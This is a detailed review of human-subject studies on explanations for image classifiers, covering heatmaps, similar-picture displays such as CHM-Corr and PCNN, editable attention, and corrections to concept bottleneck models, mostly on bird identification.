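In *HIVE* (2021), Kim, Meister and colleagues tested whether people can tell the explanation of a right label from the explanations of wrong ones. Participants saw explanations for four possible classes of the same picture and struggled to choose the one for the correct class. For BagNet, a classifier that scores small patches of a picture separately, the heatmaps for the four classes looked much alike. Showing the class names slightly lowered accuracy, perhaps because people then favoured whichever heatmap covered the object best.

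A preference for neat heatmaps would mislead developers, who often score heatmaps by how well they overlap a box drawn around the object. Nguyen and colleagues compared three such scores with how accurately people judged the labels, and no correlation was higher than 0.22. Good overlap is therefore weak evidence that a heatmap will help people make better decisions.

*Help Me Help the AI* (2022) reports interviews with 20 users of the bird-identification app Merlin. The interviews suggest that heatmaps don't explain why a highlighted region matters. One person asked, "Yes it's important, but why was it important?" Some users found example pictures useful for deciding when to trust the app, because they could make the comparison themselves. Others complained that the examples did not show which features the app had used.

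Heatmaps have had mixed results in other tasks too. The systematic review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) includes a study of an AI that answered questions about pictures, in which heatmaps helped people predict the AI's accuracy only when it was wrong. In another study, heatmaps never improved people's predictions of the AI's answers and sometimes made those predictions worse. Heatmaps have also helped people find faults in a model, but people may misinterpret them or fall into confirmation bias.

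Technical knowledge does not seem to remove the difference between the two kinds of explanation. The 2021 team repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who saw similar pictures averaged 76.67%, and the five who saw GradCAM averaged 68.00%. These groups are too small to show how large the difference is, but the researchers scored close to lay people when both saw similar pictures, and no better than lay people when both saw GradCAM.

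### How CHM-Corr matches a bird to its training pictures

The similar pictures in the 2021 study came from a search that ran after the classifier had chosen its label. CHM-Corr instead uses similar pictures to choose the label. Once it has its shortlist of 50 training pictures, it scores each one against the cardinal picture in three steps:

1. A second network, trained to find corresponding points in two pictures, locates the match for each of the cardinal picture's 49 patches. Ideally it matches beak to beak and wing to wing.
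2. CHM-Corr compares each patch of the cardinal picture with the candidate as a whole and drops the patches that score below 0.55. This should remove much of the background.
3. It measures how similar each remaining patch is to its match, and adds up the five highest similarities.

The 20 pictures with the highest totals then decide the label.

Suppose the five best pairs for a training picture of a summer tanager score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. The picture's total is 3.9, so it ranks above a training picture of a cardinal with a total of 3.6. If 12 of the top 20 pictures show summer tanagers, the classifier predicts "Summer Tanager" with 60% confidence.

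The second round of ranking can correct mistakes caused by the background. A plain nearest-neighbour classifier, which stops after comparing whole pictures, labelled an ibex in front of a cloudy sky as "parachute" because many parachute pictures have similar skies. CHM-Corr matched mostly patches of the animal and gave the right label.

The matches can serve as an explanation because they determined the ranking. The boxes on the screen mark the five pairs of patches that made up each total, so a branch covered by a box counted towards the label. But the boxes do not show why the network treats two patches as similar.

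The patches that work best for the classifier are not always the ones a birdwatcher would choose. When Nguyen and colleagues made it compare the beak, belly, tail, right wing and right foot, its accuracy on birds fell from 83.27% to about 81.5%. Matching is also slow, taking nearly two hours for 1,000 bird pictures, compared with about nine seconds for ResNet-50.

### What the boxes changed for people

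The 2022 study of CHM-Corr had 709 participants, about 60 for each display on each of the two datasets. Each person judged 30 pictures from sets in which half the labels were wrong. One group saw only ResNet-50's label and confidence. Other groups saw similar pictures from the plain nearest-neighbour classifier, or CHM-Corr's pictures with or without the boxes. Two more groups used EMD-Corr, a related classifier that finds matching patches differently.

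| Display | Birds: accuracy | Birds: wrong labels rejected | Birds: right labels rejected | ImageNet: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, label and confidence only | 65.50% | 41.2% | 10.1% | 81.56% |
| Nearest-neighbour pictures | 64.75% | 33.2% | 3.7% | 75.76% |
| CHM-Corr pictures without boxes | 65.72% | 38.8% | 7.3% | 77.56% |
| CHM-Corr pictures with boxes | 69.72% | 53.5% | 14.0% | 77.23% |

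(Some of the rejection rates follow from the published accuracy and overall rejection figures.)

On birds, people did best with CHM-Corr's boxes, and the advantage over each display without boxes was statistically significant. EMD-Corr with boxes came second, at 67.64%. Everyone, including the group with no explanation, saw six pictures of the predicted species before each question, so the study measures what pictures chosen for their similarity add to ordinary reference pictures.

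Comparing the two CHM-Corr displays is the fairest test of the boxes, because both used the same classifier and the same method of choosing pictures. With boxes, people rejected more labels, both wrong and right. They rejected 53.5% of the wrong labels, compared with 38.8% without boxes, and nearly twice as many of the right ones.

That suspicion is useful only if enough of the labels are wrong. If people kept the same rejection rates on CUB's natural mix of right and wrong labels, they would judge about 80.5% of labels correctly with the boxes and 83.7% without them. The boxes would improve decisions only if fewer than about 69% of the labels were right. By this estimate, they would make decisions worse on a full set of bird pictures but might improve them on a smaller set with doubtful labels.

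On ImageNet, people who saw only the label and confidence did best, and the boxes made no significant difference. This does not show that explanations harmed them, because each classifier made different mistakes on different pictures, and ResNet-50's mistakes may have been easier to spot. ResNet-50's confidence also came from softmax, while CHM-Corr's was a share of 20 pictures, so one classifier's percentages may have been more useful than the other's.

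In some cases, though, explanations seem to have misled people. Both ResNet-50 and EMD-Corr labelled a picture of a tow truck "cab". Everyone who saw ResNet-50's label without an explanation rejected it, but three of the six people who saw EMD-Corr's similar pictures, with or without boxes, accepted it. Nguyen and colleagues chose this picture to illustrate the problem, so it does not show how often explanations mislead people.

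### If the classifier keeps its confident labels

The team also estimated what would happen if the system accepted confident labels automatically and people judged only the rest. They reused people's earlier answers for pictures below a confidence threshold instead of running a new experiment. In the table, "classifier alone" means that the system accepts labels above the threshold and rejects those below it. Every figure counts a rejected wrong label as a success.

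| Classifier | ImageNet: classifier alone | ImageNet: with people | Birds: classifier alone | Birds: with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.11% | 88.63% | 87.38% | 87.45% |
| Nearest neighbour | 85.95% | 87.24% | 87.40% | 86.66% |
| EMD-Corr | 85.91% | 88.02% | 86.88% | 86.86% |
| CHM-Corr | 85.36% | 87.89% | 85.48% | 86.25% |

People raised accuracy by an average of 2.11 points on ImageNet but only 0.02 points on birds. CHM-Corr gained the most on birds, which fits the idea that its boxes are better suited to doubtful pictures. However, the team with the highest accuracy on both datasets used ResNet-50 and no explanation.

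The real benefit could be higher or lower than this estimate, because the reused answers came from sets in which half the labels were wrong. With ResNet-50 on birds, people would judge about 8% of the pictures. Roughly 39% of the labels in that group are right in the full test set, but only 9% were right in the reused answers. The estimate therefore mostly measures how often people reject wrong labels and hardly counts the right labels they would reject.

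### Why similar pictures persuade people of wrong labels

The nearest-neighbour display made people the most trusting. They accepted about two thirds of the wrong bird labels, compared with 59% for people who saw no explanation. This is partly because the display shows only pictures from the class that the classifier chose, and selects the ones most like the new picture. Species that a classifier confuses often look alike, so the wrong species will usually contain a few pictures that match well. People see these matches but no pictures of other species that might fit better.

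In one example, the nearest-neighbour classifier and CHM-Corr both mislabelled a Sayornis, a kind of flycatcher, as an Olive-sided Flycatcher. All four people who saw the nearest-neighbour pictures accepted the label, while all three who saw CHM-Corr's pictures and boxes rejected it.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. CHM-Corr's example pictures were more varied, which gives people more chances to notice a mismatch, and some of its boxes fell on the background, which may have made the classifier look less competent. The evidence for variety is selective, because the team measured it only in cases where everyone had failed with one display and succeeded with the other. The display without boxes, which used the same varied examples, is more informative. People rejected only 23% of all labels with it, compared with 34% when the boxes were visible, so most of the extra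 suspicion seems to come from the boxes.

### Showing the rival species

A more direct remedy is to show pictures from several classes. *PCNN* (probable-class nearest neighbours; Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) takes the classifier's five most likely classes and shows the most similar training picture from each. If a classifier calls an Elegant Tern a Caspian Tern, five pictures of Caspian Terns may all look convincing. Showing one picture from each likely species lets the person see that other terns look much the same, and the pictures may include the correct species.

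The experiment compared this display with the usual one, which shows only pictures from the predicted class. Sixty lay people from the researchers' university each judged 30 bird pictures, again from a set in which half the labels were wrong.

| | Pictures from the predicted class (33 people) | One picture from each of five classes (27 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.55% | 64.58% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
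| Right labels rejected | 9.01% | 20.22% |

Showing the rival classes more than doubled the share of wrong labels that people rejected, but it also more than doubled the share of correct labels they rejected. The classifier in this study was 88.59% accurate. If people rejected its labels at these rates on a natural mix of pictures, they would be right about 76% of the time when shown five classes and 83% when shown one. Showing five classes would work better only if fewer than about 71% of the labels were correct. Like CHM-Corr's boxes, the five-class display looks more suitable for pictures already selected by a confidence threshold, although this study did not test it on such pictures.

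The experiment also had no group that saw only the label and confidence, so it doesn't show whether the five-class display is better than no explanation. The group that saw pictures from one class scored only a little above chance, so those pictures may have made people unusually trusting. The paper overstates how badly similar pictures misled people in the 2022 study. It says they accepted 81.5% of wrong labels, but that was the share of all labels they accepted. They accepted 66.8% of the wrong ones.

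An accept-or-reject score may also undervalue the five-class display because the pictures could suggest species to replace a rejected label. One classifier ranked the right species among its ten most likely classes for 98.63% of the bird pictures, so a display of five will often include it. Nguyen and colleagues did not ask people to choose among the candidates.

A second network compares the new picture with the most similar picture from each of the ten most likely classes and estimates how likely the two are to show the same species. The system multiplies this estimate by the classifier's original confidence and ranks the classes again. This raised accuracy on birds from 85.83% to 88.59% without any human help, with an answer counted as right only if it named the right species. In the 2022 study, people judging the doubtful labels added almost nothing on birds, even by the more lenient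 measure of whether they correctly accepted or rejected a label.

### When the pictures or words contradict the label

In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024) studied how wrong explanations affect people's decisions. They tested 136 people, many recruited through birding and conservation groups. A short test divided them into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%.

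Each participant named the species in 12 pictures. For each one, they answered, saw the classifier's label with an explanation, and answered again. Half the labels were wrong. For some participants, the explanation was the three training pictures most similar to the one being classified, whatever species they showed. The others read a computer-written description, which for a Magnolia Warbler mentioned a yellow belly, a striped breast and a grey head.

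Half the explanations did not fit the predicted species. In these, at least two of the three pictures showed other species, or, for descriptions, the text contained a factual error about the predicted species. A "correct" explanation therefore agreed with the label even if the label was wrong, which is why correct explanations sometimes did more harm than incorrect ones.

The clearest case involved experts who first answered correctly and then saw a wrong label. They kept their own answer 57% of the time when the three similar pictures did not match that label, but only 29% of the time when the pictures matched it. For example, one photo of a Tennessee Warbler was labelled "Orange-crowned Warbler", but all three similar pictures showed Tennessee Warblers. An expert could recognise them and see that the label was wrong, whereas three Orange-crowned Warblers would have made the wrong label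 look convincing.

Non-experts did not benefit in the same way. The screen did not name the species in the example pictures, so people had to recognise the species themselves to notice that a picture contradicted the label. Mismatched pictures mainly made non-experts less willing to follow correct labels. Their final accuracy was 49.33% with matching pictures and 36.67% with mismatched ones. Showing non-experts pictures from outside the predicted class may therefore help only if the interface names each species.

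Errors in the written descriptions had smaller effects. Experts kept their correct first answers about as often when the description was wrong as when it was right, and non-experts followed correct labels at nearly the same rate in both cases. Adding "definitely" or "might be" to an explanation had no significant effect on how people used the label.

The final answers show how much expertise mattered.

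| Group and explanation | Accuracy before seeing the label | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, descriptions | 48% | 57% |
| Experts, pictures | 46% | 55% |
| Non-experts, descriptions | 6% | 46% |
| Non-experts, pictures | 8% | 43% |

By design, the classifier was right on exactly half the pictures. Experts with its help did better than the experts or the classifier alone. Non-experts improved greatly but still scored below 50%, so they would have done better to copy every label. A classifier that is right half the time is easier to beat than one that is right on more than 80% of bird pictures. Morrison and colleagues report tests comparing experts with non-experts, but none comparing the experts' final accuracy with the classifier's.

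A later article by the same team, *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025), is also based on 136 participants. It reports that cognitive style affects how people decide with each kind of explanation. Some people process words more easily and others pictures, so an average result for one display may hide differences between its users.

No group in the 2024 study saw the label without an explanation, so the improvements may have come mostly from the label. A label alone can improve accuracy. In a 14-person pilot for *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), participants told two species of sparrow apart with 73% accuracy on their own and 82% when they saw only the predicted label. The same caution applies to a much larger experiment by Chiaburu, Hausser and Biessmann (2024), in which 1,200 people identified biological species. Participants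 were more accurate than when they worked unaided, but that improvement alone doesn't show that the explanations were responsible.

Newer language models write explanations that are more fluent than the bird descriptions, which may make wrong labels more persuasive. The visual-puzzle experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* is some evidence for this, since people corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes when they saw a language model's explanations than when they saw probabilities. Those puzzles were not photographs with a fixed set of classes, so the size of the effect may differ for an image classifier.

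### Making the check easier

Fok and Weld's argument about verification fits much of this evidence. A person can compare a bee-eater with three lorikeets at a glance because the colours differ, but comparing two terns takes longer and works only if the person knows which small difference matters. When an explanation leaves people to do nearly all the work of identifying the bird, they have little reason to check the label, and accepting it is easier.

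Familiarity with the class helps somewhat. In the 2021 study, people said before each question whether they already knew the predicted class, and Nguyen and colleagues estimate that this knowledge accounted for about one to six points of accuracy. But a yes-or-no answer is a rough measure of what someone knows, since a person can know what a tern is without knowing how to tell one species from another.

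Clearer drawings might make labels easier to check. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) replaces the heatmap with a simple line drawing of the features behind a label, such as raised eyebrows and a dropped jaw for a surprised face. It reports that people interpreted the sketches faster than heatmaps, and that sketches of skin lesions gave lay people better support in diagnosis. A faster explanation makes checking quicker, but it could equally lead people to accept a wrong label sooner, so the important figure is again how many right and wrong labels people reject.

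### Deciding before seeing the label

Another remedy is meant to make people think for themselves before the AI can influence them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call designs with this aim cognitive forcing functions and conclude that they can reduce over-reliance on AI. One such design is to ask people for their own answer before showing them the label, which also gives them something to compare the label with.

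Answering before seeing the label is not always enough to protect people from a wrong one. Bird experts who had already chosen the right species still gave up their answer 71% of the time when a wrong label came with matching pictures. They might have done even worse if they had seen the label from the start, but Morrison and colleagues had no group that did, so their results cannot show how much answering first helped.

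Deciding first also depends on the person having a reasonable answer, but the non-experts named only 6% to 8% of the birds correctly before they saw the label.

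## Does letting people redirect the model's attention help?

A heatmap or a row of example pictures is fixed, so someone who thinks the beak should have counted for more cannot see what label the classifier would then give. CHM-Corr++, the editable version of CHM-Corr, lets them find out.

### Choosing which patches count

The user works in a loop:

1. The screen shows the photograph, CHM-Corr's label and its usual example pictures with boxes.
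2. The user selects cells on the 7-by-7 grid over the photograph.
3. CHM-Corr ranks its shortlist of training pictures again, comparing only the selected patches.
4. The screen shows the resulting label, which may be the same as before, with new example pictures and boxes.
5. The user tries other patches, or stops and accepts or rejects the original label.

In the cardinal example, adding the beak to the selection moves pictures of cardinals up the ranking until the label changes. The user then has a reason to doubt the original label, "Summer Tanager", and a possible replacement. In the experiment, though, people judged only the original label, so the new label served only as evidence for that judgment.

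### What 18 machine-learning experts did with it

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 18 people, mostly master's and doctoral students in machine learning, because they thought the interface was too complex for a first test on lay people. The participants made 1,400 decisions in batches of 20, about half of them on wrong labels. They saw CHM-Corr's ordinary explanation in 28 batches, and in the other 42 they could also redirect the model's attention. In those 42, they tried an average of 1.93 new selections per picture.

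| | Fixed explanation | Editable explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.68% | 73.57% |
| Right labels accepted | 85.21% | 86.79% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 60.13% | 59.39% |

The difference in accuracy is under one point and not statistically significant (p = 0.749). If people behaved the same way on the natural mix of bird pictures, accuracy would be about 81% with the fixed explanation and 82% with the editable one, even if they could name every bird whose label they correctly rejected. The classifier alone reaches 83.3%.

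The experiment was too small to show that editing has no effect. If each batch is treated as independent, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 6. For wrong labels alone, the range is from a loss of roughly 9 points to a gain of 8. The uncertainty is probably larger than these ranges suggest, because the same 18 people produced all 70 batches. CHM-Corr's boxes raised accuracy by four points in the 2022 study, and this experiment could have failed to detect a benefit of that size from editing. A gain of ten points or more is unlikely, at least for users like these.

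### A label that survives editing looks more trustworthy

The results look less flat when split by what happened to the label after the edit.

| Original label | After editing | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Unchanged | 90.80% |
| Right | Changed to a wrong label | 75.21% |
| Wrong | Unchanged | 52.55% |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong label | 62.11% |
| Wrong | Changed to the right label | 65.43% |

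People seem to have used the edit to test the label. If the label stayed the same, they trusted it more, which helped when it was right and hurt when it was wrong. If the label changed, they became suspicious and rejected about a quarter of the labels that had originally been right. In one case, a user's selection changed a correct "Rufous Hummingbird" label to "Anna Hummingbird", which gave the user a reason to reject the correct answer.

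With the fixed explanation, people rejected about 60% of wrong labels. With editing, they rejected fewer of the wrong labels that stayed the same after the edit and slightly more of the ones that changed, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. However, the rows contain different pictures, and a label may stay the same because the bird resembles the predicted species in every respect. Some of the differences between rows may therefore come from the pictures rather than the edits.

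How strongly a changed label counts against the original depends on how often the classifier is wrong. The averages imply that edits changed about 26% of the right labels and between 53% and 72% of the wrong ones. In the experiment, where half the labels were wrong, a changed label was a fairly good sign that the original was wrong. Among 1,000 ordinary bird pictures, however, edits at those rates would change about 220 right labels and only 90 to 120 wrong ones. A user who saw the label change would therefore do better to keep the original, which would be right about two times in three.

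Even when an edit produced the correct species, people still accepted the original wrong label more than a third of the time. They could tell which of the two labels was right only if they recognised the bird or could see the difference in the example pictures.

### When better attention is not enough

Most CUB photographs show one centred, clearly visible bird, so CHM-Corr may already be comparing sensible patches. Nguyen and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the result and expect editing to help more in complex scenes.

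An older experiment gives that idea some support. *Embedding Human Knowledge into Deep Neural Network via Attention Map* (Mitsuhara, Fukui and colleagues, 2019) used a classifier that produces a 14-by-14 map of how much each region of an image should count, then weights the image's features by that map. The researchers edited the maps for 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the classifier had mislabelled. In one photograph, the map highlighted a soccer ball and the classifier chose the label "Soccer ball". Moving the highlight to the dog beside the ball changed the label to "Dalmatian".

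The edits corrected 16.8% of the 1,000 labels. Some of these photographs contained several objects, which is where redirecting attention should work best. The editors also knew the right class and could highlight the matching object, so someone who didn't know the class would probably do worse. All the labels were wrong to begin with, so the experiment could not show how many correct labels such edits would spoil. It also did not test people's decisions.

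The other five-sixths fit the second explanation from Nguyen's team, which is that the classifier is too weak. CHM-Corr++ can only reorder the 50 training pictures on CHM-Corr's shortlist. If none of them shows the right species, no selection of patches can produce the right label. One chipping sparrow was first mislabeled as a Baird's sparrow, and the user's successive edits changed the label to clay-colored, vesper and then savannah sparrow, which were also wrong.

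Selecting the right patch requires knowing which part of the bird separates one species from another, but the team recruited participants for their knowledge of machine learning. The experiment therefore leaves open the possibility that birdwatchers would make better selections, although they would also need the tool less.

### Editing the bird instead of the grid

People can also change the picture and see whether the label changes. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared this with two less involved kinds of interaction. Their 24 participants were evenly divided between high and low expertise in machine learning and in birding. Each person tried 12 mock-ups, which combined three kinds of explanation with four ways of presenting them.

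The explanations were heatmaps, concept lists with a bar for each concept's importance, and prototypes, which match parts of the bird to typical image regions from the training pictures. Each appeared in a fixed version and three interactive ones:

- A filter had a slider that hid or revealed parts of the explanation according to their importance.
- An overlay named the nearest bird part when the user pointed at a heatmap or prototype. For a concept list, it marked where the concept appeared in the photograph.
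- An editable picture had six menus, one per bird part, each with the original feature and one alternative, such as a red or a blue wing. The picture changed with each choice, and the explanation and label changed too if the edit affected them.

Participants had about two minutes to explore each mock-up, then named the bird parts that the explanation showed as most and least important. Panigrahi's team didn't ask them whether the classifier's label was right, so the study shows how people used the tools and how much they liked them, but not whether they corrected more errors. The explanations were also mock-ups, so even someone who read them correctly would learn nothing about a working classifier.

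People preferred overlays to both the fixed explanations and the editable pictures. They also found that overlays made it easiest to connect the explanation to parts of the photograph. Twelve people said that filters made explanations less overwhelming. Overlays and filters only change how much of the underlying explanation is visible.

Editing the picture was harder. Six menus with two options each allowed 64 different birds, and one edit could alter the picture, the explanation and the label at once. Twelve participants found this overwhelming, and 11 had trouble working out which edit had caused which change. Most handled this by changing one feature at a time and restoring it before trying another, which they did in 61 of the 72 trials.

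The same edits also cleared up misunderstandings. Sixteen people were confused by the fixed concept lists, which crossed out concepts missing from the picture. Six of them worked out how to read the list by changing the bird and watching how the bars changed. One said that recolouring a part helped them understand "what the [strikethrough] is for". Twenty people found edits useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general, though ratings of understanding did not differ significantly between the four presentations.

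The design recommendations follow from these difficulties:

- Allow only one edit at a time, so that the user can tell what caused a change.
- Limit the possible edits and results to a number that people can explore.
- Make the starting view useful without any interaction, and leave it to the user whether to go further.

CHM-Corr++ follows the last recommendation but not the first two. A user can select any combination of 49 patches, so a single new selection may add the beak and drop the tail. If the label then changes, the user can't tell which change mattered. Panigrahi's team also warn that people might keep editing until the explanation agrees with what they already believed. A CHM-Corr++ user convinced that a bird is a cardinal could try patches until "Cardinal" appears.

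### Does the model depend on what the person edits?

Editing a displayed attention map doesn't help if the map has little to do with the model's answer. In *TAB*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that editing the attention maps of a model that describes the difference between two photographs had no effect on its descriptions, because the information could reach the output by other routes.

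Rahmanzadehgervi's team rebuilt the model so that all the visual information had to pass through a single map. Setting this map to zero now always produced a description saying that nothing had changed. When the team corrected the maps behind wrong descriptions, the share of descriptions that named the right object rose from 88.92% to 91.49%. The corrections came from ground-truth boxes in the dataset, and the team did not test whether people could make them. The model writes captions instead of choosing from fixed classes, and the team left image classification to later work.

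Text descriptions may be easier for people to edit than attention maps. *PEEB* (Pham, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that stores a short text for each of 12 parts of every bird species. The classifier finds the 12 parts in a photograph. For each species, it scores how well each part matches the text for that part and adds up the scores. It chooses the species with the highest total.

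In their example, the classifier labelled an eastern bluebird "Indigo Bunting" because its list of 200 species did not include the eastern bluebird. The researchers copied the bunting's 12 descriptions, rewrote the ones for the throat and wings, and added the result as a 201st species. The match score for the wings rose from 0.57 to 0.74, and "Eastern Bluebird" became the top label without retraining. The classifier's confidence in that label was only 4.45%, so a system with an ordinary confidence threshold would still send the picture to a person.

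PEEB depends on its descriptions. Shuffling them between species cut its accuracy on CUB from 64.33% to 0.88%, close to random guessing. But the classifier doesn't always link a word to the same visual feature a reader would. GPT-4 wrote the training descriptions, and in a check of 20 species about 45% of them contained errors. For example, it described the blue bunting's blue belly as "creamy white". After training on such mistakes, the classifier may connect "creamy white" with the wrong colour, so a person who corrects the text could make the label worse.

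Replacing the descriptions with revised ones therefore did not help. Pham's team instead looked for descriptions to which the classifier responded correctly, and revised those for 17 species. Accuracy on these species rose by an average of 10.8 points, and overall accuracy rose by 0.8. Each edit applies to every later picture as well as the one on the screen, so a bad edit can cause many errors. GPT-4 made the revisions using text from a birding website, and the team did not test people on image decisions.

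### Learning from the edits

Even if editing doesn't improve the current decision, it might teach people to make better ones. Hattori, Hirakawa and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from AI*, tested this with 36 novices who learned to recognise diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. Whenever learners using the app misjudged a picture, they edited the classifier's attention map until the classifier gave the right label. Highlighting a region doubled the strength of its features and left the other regions unchanged.

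After 30 minutes of practice, each learner judged 60 pictures without help.

| Practice method (12 people each) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures and correct labels, no app | 55.69% | 77.78% |
| App, ordinary classifier | 57.50% | 69.86% |
| App, classifier trained on expert-corrected maps | 53.47% | 79.44% |

This study tested people's own judgement of images after training, not their ability to correct a classifier. The best version of the app beat plain practice by less than two points, which could easily be chance in groups of 12. People who trained with an ordinary classifier did worst, even though that classifier was 94.44% accurate. Some of them complained that its highlighted regions didn't match the signs of disease they had noticed, or that their edits had little connection to its answers. An accurate classifier can evidently still train people poorly if its attention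 is on the wrong parts of the image.

A newer tool lets people rewrite the rules behind a model's decisions. In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested it with 43 people on tables of data about incomes, house prices and heart disease. People who could edit the rules predicted the model's answers better than people who could only read them. This is not surprising, since the people who could edit had written many of the rules themselves.

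The edits also lowered the model's accuracy on the data it was originally trained for, from 78.9% with read-only rules to 59.8% when people edited alone and 69.9% when the tool suggested improvements. However, the edited models did better than the read-only one on data that matched the guidelines given to participants. Whether an edit counts as a correction therefore depends on whose knowledge suits the cases the model will be used on.

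None of these tasks involved images, and Chen's team say that the method does not directly extend to vision. They suggest converting the input into concepts people can name, then letting users edit the rules that connect those concepts to the answer.

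## How does correcting a concept change the model's answer?

A concept bottleneck model predicts a label from features that people can name, so a user can correct it by answering a simple question, such as whether the bird has a crest. The model then recomputes the label, but the new label is not always better than the old one, even when the user's answer is correct.

### From picture to concepts to label

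*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits the classifier into two functions. The first, g, turns a picture x into a list of concept scores, c = g(x). The second, f, computes the label from that list alone, y = f(c). The whole classifier is y = f(g(x)), so the picture can affect the label only through the concepts. Training is expensive because it requires pictures annotated with every concept as well as the label.

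Koh's team compared three ways of training the two functions:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from pictures, while f learns to predict the label from the true concept values.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including the mistakes.
- In joint training, both learn at once by minimising the label error plus λ times the concept error. A small λ lets the concept scores drift away from their names if that improves the label.

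A correction supplies a true concept value, the only kind of input f is trained on in independent training. After sequential or joint training, a corrected value may be unlike any in f's training data.

### One correction worked through

A concept correction replaces one entry in the list c and runs f again. Suppose an invented model computes the probability of "cardinal" in two steps:

score = −3 + 2(crest) + 2(black mask) + 1(thick bill)

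probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The second step is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For one photograph of a cardinal, g predicts 0.2 for the crest, 0.9 for the black mask around the bill and 0.8 for the thick bill. The score is −3 + 0.4 + 1.8 + 0.8 = 0, which gives a probability of 0.50.

| Change | Score | Probability of "cardinal" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
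| Crest set to 1 (true) | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| Crest set to 0 (false) | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| Thick bill set to 1 (true) | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| All three set to 1 (true) | 2 | 0.88 |

Correcting the crest accounts for most of the change in the score, because the crest has a large weight and its predicted value was far from the truth. Correcting the bill changes the score very little. A model for 200 species has a formula like this for each species, so confirming the crest would also raise the scores of waxwings and other crested birds.

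An accurate correction can also lower the probability of the right label. Suppose the photograph shows a young cardinal, which has a crest and a thick bill but no black mask, and the model predicts the same three values. A user who correctly sets the mask to 0 lowers the probability of "cardinal" from 0.50 to 0.14, because the wrongly predicted mask had offset the missed crest. Correcting the crest as well raises the probability to 0.45.

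### True corrections on knees and birds

Koh's tests used oracle corrections, which means a program copied the true concept values from the dataset instead of a person judging them from the pictures. One task was to grade the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3, using 36,369 knee X-rays and ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to name the species in CUB's 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts.

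Before any corrections, the bottleneck cost nothing on knees but lowered accuracy on birds.

| Model | Knees: root mean square error, in grades | Birds: wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |

On the knee task, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The program corrected the concepts in a fixed order, which the team had chosen using separate data. On the bird task, accuracy also rose substantially, but only after the program had corrected several groups of concepts, such as all those about wing colour. It chose the groups at random, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird in the picture.

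As expected, the effect of corrections depended on how f was trained. On the knee data, the independent model did slightly worse than the other two without corrections, but better than both once the program had replaced all ten concepts with their true values. The same replacement slightly increased the error of a joint model with a very small λ.

These results are a best case, especially for birds. Koh's team replaced the original bird annotations with a majority vote for each species, so if most crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, every crow was. A correction therefore gives the model the typical value for the right species, even if the bird in the photograph looks different. The team corrected only features visible in the photograph, but they still call the results optimistic because real experts make mistakes.

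The knee results are closer to what one expert could provide, since most of the concept values came from a single radiologist reading that X-ray. Koh and colleagues take the results as a hint that a radiologist and a model together could outperform either alone, but say that studies with people would be needed to show this. Knees suit the method unusually well because radiologists use these same concepts to assign the grade.

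### Which concept to ask about first

Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024) report in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* that an ordinary concept bottleneck model needs an average of 13 corrections per picture to raise its accuracy on the CUB bird dataset from about 68% to 90%. Each correction covers one of 28 groups of concepts. Answering 13 questions about a bird's plumage may take as much effort as looking the bird up in a field guide, so the order of the questions matters.

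A common rule is to ask about the concept whose score is closest to 0.5. Singhi's team found that this works much better than asking at random, but the rule ignores how much each concept matters for the label. In the cardinal example, the crest at 0.2 and the bill at 0.8 are equally uncertain, although the crest counts twice as much.

A better rule for this case is to calculate how much each possible answer would change the label's probability. Treating the crest score of 0.2 as a probability gives a 20% chance that the answer is yes, which would raise the probability of "cardinal" by 0.33, and an 80% chance that it is no, which would lower it by 0.10. The average size of the change is about 0.15, compared with about 0.08 each for the mask and the bill, so the crest comes first.

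Rules like this need only a little more computing. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) gives the total time for one rule that takes account of the label as one run of g, the equivalent of three runs of f, and the person's time for each concept. The person's time will usually be by far the largest part. The paper also considers sharing a fixed number of corrections across a batch of pictures, so that difficult pictures can get more than easy ones.

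Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead fix one order for all pictures before training. They build the list one concept at a time, always adding the concept with the highest value of

information about the label − average information shared with the concepts already on the list

Once "red breast" is on the list, "red chest" adds almost nothing, so a concept such as beak shape comes next. The model has a separate label function for the first 8 concepts, the first 16, and so on, and a user can stop at any of these points.

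Oracle corrections on birds raised accuracy from 73.2% to 88.7% after 16 concepts and to 98.5% after 32. With a single label function for all 112 concepts, the same corrections gave only 83.0% and 91.9%, so the order explains only part of the gain. If all birds of a species share the same concept values, as in Koh's version of CUB, 32 true answers also nearly identify the species.

Results on the other datasets varied widely. On LAD, which has 256 concepts, accuracy began to recover only after about 125 corrections, even when they were made in the chosen order. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's theoretical result that the number of corrections grows only logarithmically with the number of concepts. That result assumes that the need for further corrections falls off quickly.

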